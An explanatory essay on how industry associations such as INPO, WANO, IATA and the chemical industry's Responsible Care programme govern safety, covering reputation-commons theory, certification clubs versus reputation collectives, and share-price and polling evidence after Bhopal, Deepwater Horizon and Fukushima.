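# Industry associations and the safety of high-risk technologies: how private standards work, in China and elsewhere

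## What industry associations do about safety

An industry association is a body that firms in one industry form and fund to act for them. Most associations lobby governments and offer their members services such as training and market data. A few, in industries such as nuclear power, air transport and chemicals, also write safety standards for their members or check whether members meet them. Scholars call this work private governance, because firms or other non-state bodies, not governments, make and apply the rules. These rules lack the force of law. Some apply across borders. For example, engineers from one country's reactors inspect reactors in another.

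China's airlines and nuclear plants built strong safety records, although observers expected the country to be prone to accidents in high-risk technologies. The nuclear plants did so without an independent regulator or binding international rules. Ding and Li (2026) give part of the credit to industry associations that they call reputation collectives. These associations try to admit every firm, keep safety results private and help the weakest members improve, because one firm's accident harms all. The better-known alternative is the certification club, which publicly identifies the firms that meet its standard and denies its benefits to the rest.

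American writers usually call an industry association a "trade association". Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes one as a non-profit organisation of competitors in a single industry, which firms join voluntarily, fund through dues and govern through a board of their executives. An association that presses its members hard therefore risks losing them and their dues. Chinese associations fit this description less well, so the word "private" needs some care in China. Shanghai Municipality (2026) defines them in similar terms, as registered bodies of firms and individuals in the same or related business, but also requires their work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. In April 2026 the central Party and government leadership issued a reform plan to cut what Caixin's *China's Industry Groups Must Serve the Market* (2026) calls the "lingering ties" between such groups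 and the government.

### Four associations and three accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation reached the public, but the accident showed how poorly the industry had prepared its operators.

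That December the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Accounts differ on who prompted them. INPO's *Our history* describes the institute as a response to the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), the utilities acted without federal direction and the commission approved of the idea later. The dates favour the second account. A steering committee under Bill Lee of Duke Power was already at work on 5 September, when Loftness (1979), of the Electric Power Research Institute, sent a draft paper on INPO to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The Kemeny Commission did not report until the end of October. The utilities were still under some government pressure, because a presidential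 inquiry was looking into their conduct while they drew up their plan.

INPO's members are the companies licensed to operate or build commercial reactors in the United States. INPO counts 22 of them and reports that every licence holder has been a member continuously. An INPO executive vice president told Gallier (2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that it has a staff of 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its teams evaluate every plant and its corporate headquarters against performance objectives that INPO writes with the industry. INPO also runs the accreditation of training programmes, analyses accidents and near misses, and sends help to plants. In 2006 the utilities lent it more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on evaluation teams.

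The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, led nuclear operators to apply the same idea internationally. A reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. On 15 May 1989 nuclear operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that WANO was meant to help prevent accidents and to improve the industry's public image. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors.

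WANO's main instrument is the peer review, an inspection of one member's site by experienced staff from other members. The first was at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, once recorded WANO's goal as reviewing each unit at least every six years. According to WANO's *Peer review*, the association moved towards a review every four years, with a follow-up halfway, after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and it also reviews how decisions at company headquarters affect safety. A plant's safety can decline considerably in four years. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* describes a newer system in which WANO collects around 60 indicators on each reactor every quarter, including whether the maintenance backlog is growing. This allows more frequent benchmarking, the comparison of a member's safety indicators with those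 of other members.

The *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the International Air Transport Association (IATA) traces the association to a meeting of 57 airlines in Havana in April 1945, rather than to an accident. The Canadian Parliament gave it legal form that December. IATA says its 340 member airlines carry over 80% of the world's air traffic. In 2003 it introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline manages and controls its operations. An airline must stay on the IOSA register to remain a member, and airlines outside IATA may also take the audit.

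On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Nash treats the disaster as the defining event in the chemical industry's loss of public trust. In 1989 the main American chemical association made Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme, a condition of membership. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) was founded the same year. Bizcommunity's *International Council of Chemical Associations* explains that the ICCA's members are trade associations, so chemical companies belong only indirectly. The ICCA sets features that every national version of Responsible Care must have and leaves the national associations to check companies. Wacker, a German chemical company, says the programme covers more than 65 countries.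 Chief executives can also sign a global charter, first published in 2006, and the ICCA reports that more than 300 heads of Chinese companies gathered in Shanghai when China's industry signed on.

### Lobbying, writing standards and checking compliance

An association may lobby, write standards or check compliance, and IATA does all three. Its stated mission is to "represent, lead & serve" the airlines, and its *Annual Review 2026* (2026) has chapters on taxation and safety. The ICCA coordinates both Responsible Care and common positions on policy.

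The nuclear operators lobby through bodies other than their safety associations. INPO stays out of public, media and legislative campaigns for nuclear power on the ground that they would damage its objectivity and might lead it to lose its tax status. When Gallier asked about proposals to change radiation dose limits, the INPO executive replied that "we're not involved in policymaking". Internationally, a separate body, the World Nuclear Association, represents the industry and seeks to influence decision-makers, according to its *Our association*. The separation is incomplete, because INPO takes part in industry working groups that discuss regulatory questions with the NRC. INPO says these talks have ended some duplicate work.

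Whether an association lobbies affects how far to trust its account of itself. Nash suggests that environmental codes serve mainly to ward off regulation and only secondarily to reduce harm. An association that lobbies can cite its safety standard as a reason for governments not to regulate, so it has a motive to present the standard as a success whether or not it made anyone safer. WANO and INPO have less of that motive, though the companies that pay for them also pay for the industry's lobbying.

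The standards tend to be broad. INPO's objectives describe a well-run plant and often exceed legal requirements, and INPO concedes that plants find them hard to meet consistently. WANO's *Performance Objectives* (2024) are meant for plants of every technology and culture. Companies that follow the American chemical code are expected to reduce the risks of distribution in ways "appropriate to the risk level", and each company decides what is appropriate. A reader cannot tell from the text how demanding such a standard is, because that depends on who checks compliance and how.

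Nash ranks codes by how reliably they lead to action. Codes that only require managers to declare their commitment rank lowest, followed by those that require policies, then targets, then audits. Codes that require firms to publish their results rank highest. Checks on compliance can also be shallow. When the American chemical association introduced optional outside verification in 1994, the verifiers would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but not judge whether the plan would work. INPO's evaluators, by contrast, watch the plant operate and score it.

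### Private standards, law and intergovernmental rules

Reactor operators in the United States are legally subject to the NRC, which verifies compliance with federal regulations, and voluntarily belong to INPO. INPO's sanctions range from a conversation between chief executives to suspension of membership, though it had never suspended a member as of 2007. Its inspections may still be more demanding than the NRC's. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

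Membership is voluntary, so new companies can choose not to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs took part in INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. In July 2026 TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a member.

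Regulators can also give private standards official backing. In January 1985 Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a national academy to train nuclear plant staff. According to a history published by the NRC, the regulator instead endorsed INPO's accreditation of training programmes two months later, while keeping responsibility for evaluating the operators' training. Accreditation is still the only part of INPO's work tied directly to federal regulation. However, Nieh has defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If INPO did much to build that culture, the government is now relying on a body it does not control.

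The members of intergovernmental bodies are states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards, which governments can choose whether to write into national law. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also part of the United Nations system, has more authority. A 1944 treaty requires its member states to apply its standards or give notice that they differ, and each state then enforces its own rules on its airlines. A Chinese airline's better safety record might therefore be due to ICAO's rules and the Chinese regulator that applies them, with IATA adding little. Nuclear power has no binding equivalent, so an industry association could have made more of a difference there.

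Like industry associations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is non-governmental, but its members are national standards institutes and it writes standards for every kind of business. Separate companies sell certificates of compliance with those standards. ISO does not represent any one industry and loses little if a certified chemical plant explodes.

### Where the claim applies

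Ding and Li limit their claim to industries where accidents can be catastrophic and where firms share a reputation, so that outsiders blame the whole industry for one firm's accident. Their list of ten includes nuclear power, air transport and chemicals, with AI models as a potential case. Both conditions are necessary because small accidents attract little public attention, and when customers can tell a careful firm from a careless one, the careful firm gains more by distinguishing itself than by helping its rivals.

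Such industries seem to be uncommon. Writing in the early 2000s, Nash found environmental codes in only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Most covered industries that the public distrusted. People could hardly tell the companies in these industries apart, because they sold materials to other firms rather than to households. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in March 1989, public opinion of all oil companies fell, and their association launched a code the next year. Drug makers had no such code and planned none. Nash cites an estimate that side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, but people could feel the benefit of a medicine for themselves. Textile makers did have a code, but it was closer to a certification club. They wanted to set their goods apart from cheap imports, and only about a third of the association's members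 took part.

Nash's survey helps to explain why an association adopts a code, but it cannot settle whether the code works. INPO's figures show how hard that is to establish. In the early 1980s the typical American reactor produced 63 percent of its possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and a reactor that keeps running earns more money. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

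Researchers have several ways to study whether and how an association made firms safer. Theory can identify the conditions under which competitors would pay for each other's safety. Share prices and opinion polls after an accident show whether investors and the public punish the other firms. People who have worked inside an association can describe what made members comply, though many of them have a stake in its reputation. Comparisons of members with non-members come closer to measuring an effect, provided that researchers can rule out a selection effect, in which careful firms were simply the ones that joined. Selection can also distort the accident statistics that associations publish about themselves.

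In China, nearly every relevant firm may belong to an industry association, which would leave few non-members for comparison, so researchers have turned to process tracing. They take competing explanations of one case and look for the evidence that should exist if each were true. Accident inquiries reveal failures, including what inspectors saw but kept confidential. AI developers have only begun to form such associations, so it is still unclear whether an accident at one company would damage the others and whether competitors would let each other's staff inspect their operations.

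## Theory: why competitors would pay for each other's safety

Competing firms do not usually pay for each other's improvements. Scholars explain the exceptions by treating an industry's reputation as a resource that all its firms share and any one of them can damage. The same theory also gives reasons to expect cooperation to fail.

### Reputation as a commons

A commons is a resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, that many people use and nobody can easily keep others out of. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users will ruin a commons, because each keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later described communities that protected forests, fisheries and groundwater without a government or a private owner in charge. They succeeded where they could agree on rules, see who broke them and enforce them.

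Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* extends Ostrom's argument to industries that share no physical resource. The American utilities that founded INPO shared a reputation, in that one firm's conduct changed how outsiders judged the rest. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". King, Lenox and Barnett called this kind of shared reputation a "reputation commons" in 2002.

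Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* gives several reasons why outsiders judge firms together. Firms in one industry use similar technology and management, so a failure at one suggests that others may have the same fault. Outsiders also lack the knowledge to tell firms apart, or find it too expensive to acquire. And people remember extreme events easily, which leads them to overestimate how typical those events are. Better information about each firm would help outsiders tell firms apart. It would do less to ease concern about shared faults, because a well-run reactor may have the same design flaw as a badly run one.

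A firm with a good reputation can also suffer for its competitors' conduct. Barnett and King give the example of a fee the United States government charged all chemical producers to clean up toxic waste dumps. Officials could not establish which firms had contributed to the dumps, so careful producers paid too.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that a careful firm can protect its reputation by publishing its own safety record. Outsiders cannot interpret one firm's figures without comparable figures from its competitors, and the firm that publishes gives its critics more material. Activists often target a company because it is large and visible. Yue and Ingram add that activists may even prefer companies with high standards, which are more likely to give in. If a firm cannot protect its reputation alone, it has to work with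 its competitors.

### More firms, weaker incentives

In 1996 the economist Jean Tirole modelled a group in which outsiders can observe each member's past conduct only imperfectly. Outsiders therefore judge each member partly by the group's record, and newcomers can suffer for misconduct that happened before they joined. In this model, low corruption lasts only when outsiders have good information about individual members. Tirole did not consider the group's size.

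Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, added the number of firms to the problem. They took Washington apples as their case. Shoppers cannot taste an apple before buying it and do not know who grew it, so they rely on the average quality of past Washington apples. Each grower decides how much to spend on quality, knowing that the price depends on this common reputation. The industry settles where:

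p′(R) = (1 + rN/s) × c′(q)

Here p′(R) is the extra price each firm would receive if the industry's reputation, R, rose slightly, and c′(q) is the cost to one firm of slightly raising its own quality, q. N is the number of firms, r is the yearly rate at which they discount future income, and s is the speed at which buyers' opinions catch up with actual quality.

Suppose that r is 5% a year and s is 50% a year. A single firm would improve its product until another dollar of cost raised its price by only $1.10. Ten firms would stop when another dollar spent by each would still raise each one's price by $2, and a hundred firms would stop at $11. Each firm bears the whole cost of its effort but shares the benefit with all the others, so quality falls as the number of firms grows.

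The problem is worse when buyers learn slowly. If their opinions adjust at 5% a year instead of 50%, the figure for ten firms rises from $2 to $11. Major accidents are much rarer than bad apples, so the public may take many years to notice that an industry has become less careful.

Winfree and McCluskey consider two remedies. One is an enforceable minimum standard, which leaves every firm better off because it stops each from free-riding on the others' reputation. The other is a threat by firms to lower their own quality for a time if their shared reputation falls below an agreed level. In a dangerous industry that threat is hard to believe, because firms would have to punish a careless competitor by running their own plants less safely. A minimum standard looks more practical, but someone has to check that firms meet it.

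*The economics of collective brands* examines a group that can observe each member's investment perfectly and expel any member that does not invest. In such a group, the incentive to invest grows with the number of members, because a good collective reputation is worth more than a separate one. A large membership is therefore a problem mainly for associations that cannot see what their members do or cannot act on it.

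### Safety as a weakest-link good

Winfree and McCluskey assume that reputation depends on average quality, but after a nuclear accident, few people would be reassured to learn that the average reactor was well run. Economists use the term "weakest-link good" for something that benefits a whole group but depends on whoever contributes least. If several landowners each build a stretch of the sea wall around an island, the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects them all.

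Free-riding is a smaller problem here than with most shared goods, because a landowner who lets one stretch of the wall fall below the rest floods along with everyone else. Building higher than the neighbours is a waste, so owners with similar means and needs have good reason to match each other.

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) shows that parties need a common policy only when they differ, and that their agreement then fails unless some of them pay others. With these payments, the differences can even make cooperation easier. This suggests that an industry's safety association needs some way for strong firms to help weak ones, with money or experienced staff.

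Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, combined the two ideas. They argue that industry reputation is increasingly a weakest-link good, drawing on European chlorine producers' efforts to restore their industry's reputation. Ding and Li's theory of reputation collectives builds on this argument.

The weakest-link model fits reputation better than it fits safety. The chance of an accident somewhere in an industry is roughly the sum of its firms' risks. If nine firms each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has a risk of 2%, the total is about 2.9%. The tenth firm accounts for more than two-thirds of that, so it is the obvious firm to improve first. But if the firms were equally risky, spending everything on one of them would make little sense.

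Some evidence also suggests that people cooperate less well than the theory implies. In an experiment reported in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), participants could form an institution to coordinate their contributions. Under standard theory, they should have reached the best outcome available to the group, but they did not. The results fitted only a model in which people reason imperfectly. Executives advised by engineers and lawyers might do better, but they would also have more to disagree about.

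### Certification clubs and reputation collectives

A certification club tries to give the firms that meet its standard a reputation of their own. A reputation collective assumes that firms cannot separate their reputations, so it tries to protect their shared reputation by helping the weakest firms improve.

The choice between them depends on whether an association can deny a good reputation to outsiders. Barnett and King set out the conditions that make membership of a club a credible signal. Poor performers must lose more than they gain by joining, while good performers must gain enough to want to join. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Customers, regulators or others must be able to reward or punish firms individually. This last condition can fail after a catastrophe, for example if a government closes every reactor of a certain type.

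Clubs and collectives also differ in how many members they want. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, note that new members at first make a club's reputation cheaper for each member to maintain. But if every firm belonged, membership would no longer distinguish any of them. A collective wants every firm to join, because an accident at a single firm outside it could harm all the members.

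Pressure on a club's members is public, because a firm that loses its certificate may have to explain this to customers and officials. In a collective, the pressure is private and comes from other members who know the results. Publishing a bad result could frighten the public about the whole industry, which the collective exists to prevent. It could also make plant managers less willing to show inspectors their problems. But keeping results private makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the pressure works.

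Potoski and Prakash make the best case for clubs in their study of ISO 14001, a 1996 standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and having an outside auditor check it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant. In return, the plant could advertise its certificate. All nine environmental regulators they interviewed took certification as a sign of some commitment, but only one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers.

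In their account, firms accept the cost of joining to share the club's good name, and outside audits stop them from shirking afterwards. The audits may also build trust, since members are more willing to make an effort when they believe that others are doing the same. The club does not have to permanently exclude weak firms. ISO 14001 is open to plants with poor legal records if they are willing to meet the standard, so these plants can earn the benefit by improving at their own expense. Potoski and Prakash found that certification improved compliance with air-pollution law.

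Ding and Li's case for collectives applies where that reward is too small or the shared damage too great. A weak firm may stay outside the club and remain dangerous because its customers do not care about certificates or because it lacks the skill to meet the standard. Certification then protects the other firms only if the public still distinguishes them from the weak firm after an accident. In an industry such as nuclear power, they might do better to send the weak firm their own engineers. Even a selfish firm would agree to this if the help cost less than the damage it prevented.

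### A worked example

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, every firm would lose $200m if any one of them had an accident. Nine of the firms have a negligible risk of causing one. The tenth has a 2% chance of an accident each year and could halve that chance by spending $15m a year. Its expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $4m to $2m a year. The firm would be spending $15m to save $2m, so it decides against the improvement.

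The other nine would also save $2m each, or $18m together. If the weak firm pays the $2m that the improvement is worth to it, the nine have to pay the remaining $13m, or $1.44m each, which is less than they save.

Each of the nine would still prefer to pay nothing and let the others pay. If two refuse, the remaining seven pay $1.86m each, which is still less than each saves. If a third refuses, the last six would have to pay $2.17m each, which is more than each saves, and the deal fails. So when exactly seven are paying, none of them gains by leaving, because the deal would then end.

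Lenox describes something similar in voluntary industry programmes, where a critical number of firms may keep a programme going even though each would like to free-ride. Firm size also matters. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that a company such as Du Pont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would join a safety programme whatever the others did. In the example, a firm with $1.3 billion at stake could pay the whole $13m and be no worse off.

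A larger industry would have more money available, but its firms would be more tempted to refuse to pay. With 99 strong firms instead of nine, each could pay as little as $0.13m. But seven would still be enough to fund the improvement, so 92 could refuse, and each firm might reasonably hope to be one of them. Caparrós and Finus find that agreements tend to be more stable when most parties would do little on their own and a few would do a lot, which is the opposite of having one weak firm among many strong ones.

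Now suppose the nine strong firms get certificates that customers and officials trust. An accident at the weak firm then costs each strong firm $50m instead of $200m.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost to each strong firm | Yearly risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No action | $4m | 2% |
| All nine help the weak firm | $3.44m | 1% |
| Seven help and two refuse | $3.86m for a firm that pays, $2m for one that refuses | 1% |
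| Certification without help | $1m, plus the cost of the certificate | 2% |

Strong firms would choose certification unless it cost each of them more than $2.44m a year. But certification would also remove their reason to help the weak firm. Once they were certified, halving the weak firm's risk would save the nine strong firms only $4.5m in total, much less than the $13m they would have to pay. Help stops being worthwhile once certification reduces each strong firm's loss below about $144m. An association can therefore lose its members' support for helping weak firms even if certificates only partly protect those members.

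The public would still face the 2% risk unless the lack of a certificate cost the weak firm more than $13m a year, perhaps in lost customers or higher insurance premiums. The firm would then pay for the improvement itself, and the risk would fall to 1%, as it does with the subsidy. Whether a club makes the public safer depends on how much exclusion hurts the firms that most need to improve.

### Joining for cover and shirking

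The example assumes that help works and that certificates are honest. Many economists doubt that voluntary programmes can ensure either without penalties. King and Lenox describe two ways such programmes fail. In adverse selection, poor performers join to disguise their records, and the association cannot keep them out. In moral hazard, members appear to follow a standard but avoid the effort it requires, because the association cannot observe or punish them.

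Membership can be valuable to a careless firm. After an accident, the firm can cite its membership as evidence that it took safety seriously, and in court it can argue that it followed accepted practice. A common programme can also act as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without the programme, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and those differences might reveal which firms were careful. When they all follow the same programme, they look alike until outsiders can measure what each firm does.

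Adverse selection is mainly a danger to clubs, because a collective wants poor performers to join. Moral hazard may be worse in a collective, because a firm that expects help has a reason to delay improvements it would otherwise have made, or to exaggerate what they cost. In the worked example, the weak firm could refuse to contribute even its own $2m. The other nine would still gain by paying the whole $15m, at $1.67m each, but the deal would fail if more than one of them refused.

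Associations can impose few strong penalties. Lenox notes that American competition law prevents competitors from jointly boycotting a firm, and that fines would worry the authorities. A member can also avoid punishment by leaving. He expects some participants in any programme to be leaders that make real improvements and others to be laggards that join for the legitimacy. A membership list alone does not identify the laggards. Some firms outside the programme free-ride, while a few improve on their own.

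An association may also protect its industry's reputation without making anyone safer. Barnett and King note that firms can lobby together against new rules or share the cost of advertising. Firms can also reassure the public quickly after an accident, or explain the risks beforehand so that an accident is less of a surprise. People tend to react less to a train crash than to a small incident at a nuclear waste site, because they think they understand trains. Such openness may be honest, but it limits the damage an accident does to the industry's reputation without making one less likely, so a calmer public is not evidence that the industry's plants have improved.

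### Pressure without formal penalties

Other scholars reply that members can influence each other without fines or expulsion. King and Lenox group the possible influences under three headings.

Coercive pressure includes exposure and embarrassment. An association can publish the names of members that fall behind, or reveal their results only to other chief executives in a closed meeting. The American chemical association considered this kind of shaming its most effective way to pressure firms, and it held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems. But shaming works only if others believe the results. In the programme's early years, chemical companies assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, so a company could avoid embarrassment by overstating its progress. That would be harder if inspectors from other companies checked its work.

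Normative pressure works by changing what managers see as part of their job. The chemical industry's code, for example, extended a company's responsibility from its own site to the whole life of its products. Managers who accept such a norm may follow it even when nobody is checking, but outsiders can't easily tell them from managers who only say they accept it.

Mimetic pressure leads firms to copy practices that work elsewhere. Codes and workshops can spread technical knowledge that would take a firm years to acquire alone. No penalty is needed if the improvement also benefits the firm that makes it, for instance by preventing costly shutdowns. The weak firm in the worked example would still not act, because it already knows how to reduce its risk but would lose money by doing so. It needs a subsidy or some other pressure.

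Yue and Ingram think that formal penalties can work under the right conditions. They studied the New York Clearing House Association, a group of commercial banks that could all suffer when a panic damaged confidence in one of them. The association could inspect, punish and exclude its members. The banks were a close community and had cooperated before, which made it easier for them to watch each other and gave them more to lose by breaking the rules. Competition law and the growth of government regulation later limited what such groups could legitimately do.

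Exclusion works less well as a penalty in a reputation collective than in a club. A club that expels a poor performer protects the value of its certificate. If a collective expels a nuclear operator, the operator loses the collective's inspections and technical help but keeps running its reactors, and an accident there would still harm the remaining members. The operator may therefore doubt that the others would expel it.

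## Share prices and polls: does one firm's accident hurt the others?

Ding and Li's theory applies only where firms share a reputation. Researchers have tested whether they do by measuring competitors' share prices after an accident and by polling the public.

### How an event study works

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If they think an explosion at one chemical plant will bring stricter rules or lost sales for every chemical company, all the companies' shares should fall. But share prices also move every day for unrelated reasons. An event study tries to remove those movements by estimating the return a share would have had without the accident and comparing it with the actual return.

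The simplest version relies on how the share usually moves with the stock market:

expected return = a + b × market return

Researchers estimate a and b from the period before the accident. Barnett and King used the previous 254 trading days, about a year. Suppose a is zero and b is 0.8. If the market falls 1% on the day of the accident, the share should fall 0.8%. If the share falls 3% instead, its "abnormal return" is −2.2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the total effect.

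Researchers have to decide how many days to include. The death toll at Bhopal took many days to emerge, so a short period might miss part of the reaction, but a long one takes in more unrelated news. Barnett and King stopped at the fifth day. An accident can also change the relationship the estimate relies on. Barnett (2007), in *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, cites a finding that b for Union Carbide fell by half after the disaster, from about 1.08 to 0.54. Estimates over months or years are therefore less reliable than those over a few days.

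### Chemical companies before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King studied 735 American companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched news reports and found 359 possible accidents. They kept 92, after dropping those with too little detail, those that injured nobody and those that coincided with other important news about the company. They also left out Bhopal because it was so extreme, so their results show how investors reacted to more ordinary accidents before and after it.

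Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the chemical industry about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, close to the 1.0% that the companies that had the accidents lost on average over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other companies was negligible.

The evidence for the rise after Bhopal is thin. The study pairs each accident with the share price of every other company, which gives 30,751 observations, but only about 4% of them date from before Bhopal, and those probably come from a handful of accidents. Chemical shares also tend to move together, so hundreds of observations from one accident contain much less information than the same number of independent observations.

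Other evidence from the time does point the same way. An insurance broker said in 1985 that Bhopal had given insurers "an excuse to say no", and that they were turning away even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. So companies that had nothing to do with Bhopal had more trouble getting insurance.

The later fall in losses is based on far more observations, but other things changed around 1990 too. Memories of Bhopal may have faded, although Barnett and King tested this explanation and found that the time since Bhopal did not account for the change. Chemical plants also had to report their toxic releases to the federal government from 1987, which may have made later accidents less surprising.

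### Who gained from Responsible Care

Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care worked as a certification club by comparing how members' and non-members' shares fared when another company had an accident. Members' shares held up no better than non-members'.

Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the American chemical association lowered other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards, it lowered them by about 0.3 points less. Once Barnett and King allowed for this change, they found no clear sign of wider improvement. That makes fading memories a less likely explanation, because they should have softened the reaction to non-members' accidents as well.

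Members were therefore protecting the whole industry, including companies that had not joined. This fits a reputation collective better than a certification club, but it also means non-members could free-ride.

The study measured only how investors reacted to each accident, so the result could have been the same even if members' accidents had become more common. Barnett and King suspect that the programme worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, and companies helped each other respond quickly to emergencies. But the study did not measure how much any company communicated, so this explanation is still a guess.

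*Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* gives a different answer about who gained. It finds that the volatility of chemical shares, meaning the size of their swings in either direction, rose after Bhopal and later fell for members of Responsible Care but not for non-members. Both results could be true if investors became more certain of what members were worth but still sold members' shares as readily as non-members' when another company had an accident. In that case, membership brought some private benefit, which would help explain why companies paid for a programme that also protected their competitors.

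### What the public thought of chemical and oil companies

Polls worried chemical executives as well. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. People thought the industry did not put safety first and did not listen to the public. The figures come from the industry's own association. They also cover a whole decade, so we cannot tell from them how much of the fall was due to Bhopal.

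The industry's polls also found that most people did not distinguish individual companies from the industry as a whole. People who lived within a few miles of a plant did, presumably because they knew something about the company that ran it. This suggests that companies share a reputation partly because most people know little about each one.

Oil companies fared differently after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig, which BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. *Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) uses surveys that score each brand from −100 to +100. It estimates how BP would have scored without the spill by taking a weighted average of other brands' scores, mainly Shell's, that had closely matched BP's score beforehand. BP fell more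 than 50 points below this estimate. It recovered almost half of the loss within 18 months but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017.

They then compared eight other oil brands with combinations of brands from outside the industry and found no sign that the spill had damaged the oil brands. Even Arco, which BP owned, seems to have been unharmed. The measure averages more than seven years of scores, so it could miss damage that lasted only a few months. Still, the contrast with the chemical industry is large, perhaps because motorists see oil companies' names at filling stations.

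McGuire and colleagues also found no significant effect on other oil companies' shares. This result is much weaker, because they found no significant long-term effect on BP's own shares using the same method. BP's returns were about 27% lower over two years, but many companies unconnected with the spill had equally large swings. A method that can't detect a loss of that size would also miss a loss of 1%, like those in the chemical industry.

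Looking at single days gives a different result. *The market's reaction to unexpected, catastrophic events* examined the dates on which investors received important news about the spill. Oil and gas shares had abnormal returns on most of those dates, so investors apparently thought the spill mattered to other oil companies. But the companies' shares did not all react in the same way.

### Fukushima and the fear of regulation

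After one firm's accident, investors may sell another company's shares because they think worse of how that company runs its own plants, or because they expect the government to impose new rules on every firm. The Fukushima accident helps to separate these two reasons because governments reacted to it so differently.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). In *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy*, Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) studied energy companies' shares in four countries. Their estimates adjusted for market movements, company size and how highly investors valued a company relative to its assets. The table gives the average abnormal return over the first five trading days.

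| Country | Nuclear utilities | Alternative energy companies |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9% | +3.2% (not significant) |
| Germany | −6.4% (weak evidence) | +39.6% |
| France | −6.3% (weak evidence) | +13.4% |
| United States | −3.2% (not significant) | −0.5% (not significant) |

The French figures, and the Japanese one for alternative energy, each come from a single company. Without TEPCO, the average loss of Japan's nuclear utilities shrinks to 3.0%, which is still statistically significant. Kawashima and Takeda (2012), in *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices*, found that Japanese utilities with nuclear plants lost more than those without, so the earthquake's general effect on the electricity business can't explain all of the nuclear utilities' loss.

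The German government announced on 14 March that it would reconsider its nuclear policy and move faster to alternative energy, and shares in German solar companies soared. Ferstl and colleagues conclude that investors expected policy to change in Germany and France but not in the United States. If investors had mainly learned that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought, shares in American utilities should also have fallen more clearly.

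The accident also became likely to cost Japan's other utilities money directly, however well they ran their own plants. On 13 April, news emerged that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask the other utilities to pay some of the compensation. Their shares all fell significantly that day, while TEPCO's did not.

Losses of this kind give firms the same reason to prevent each other's accidents as a damaged reputation would. But an industry could also limit them by lobbying against new rules or against a plan to share compensation. A fall in competitors' share prices therefore supports the claim that firms share the cost of an accident, but does not show that they will respond by helping the weakest firm.

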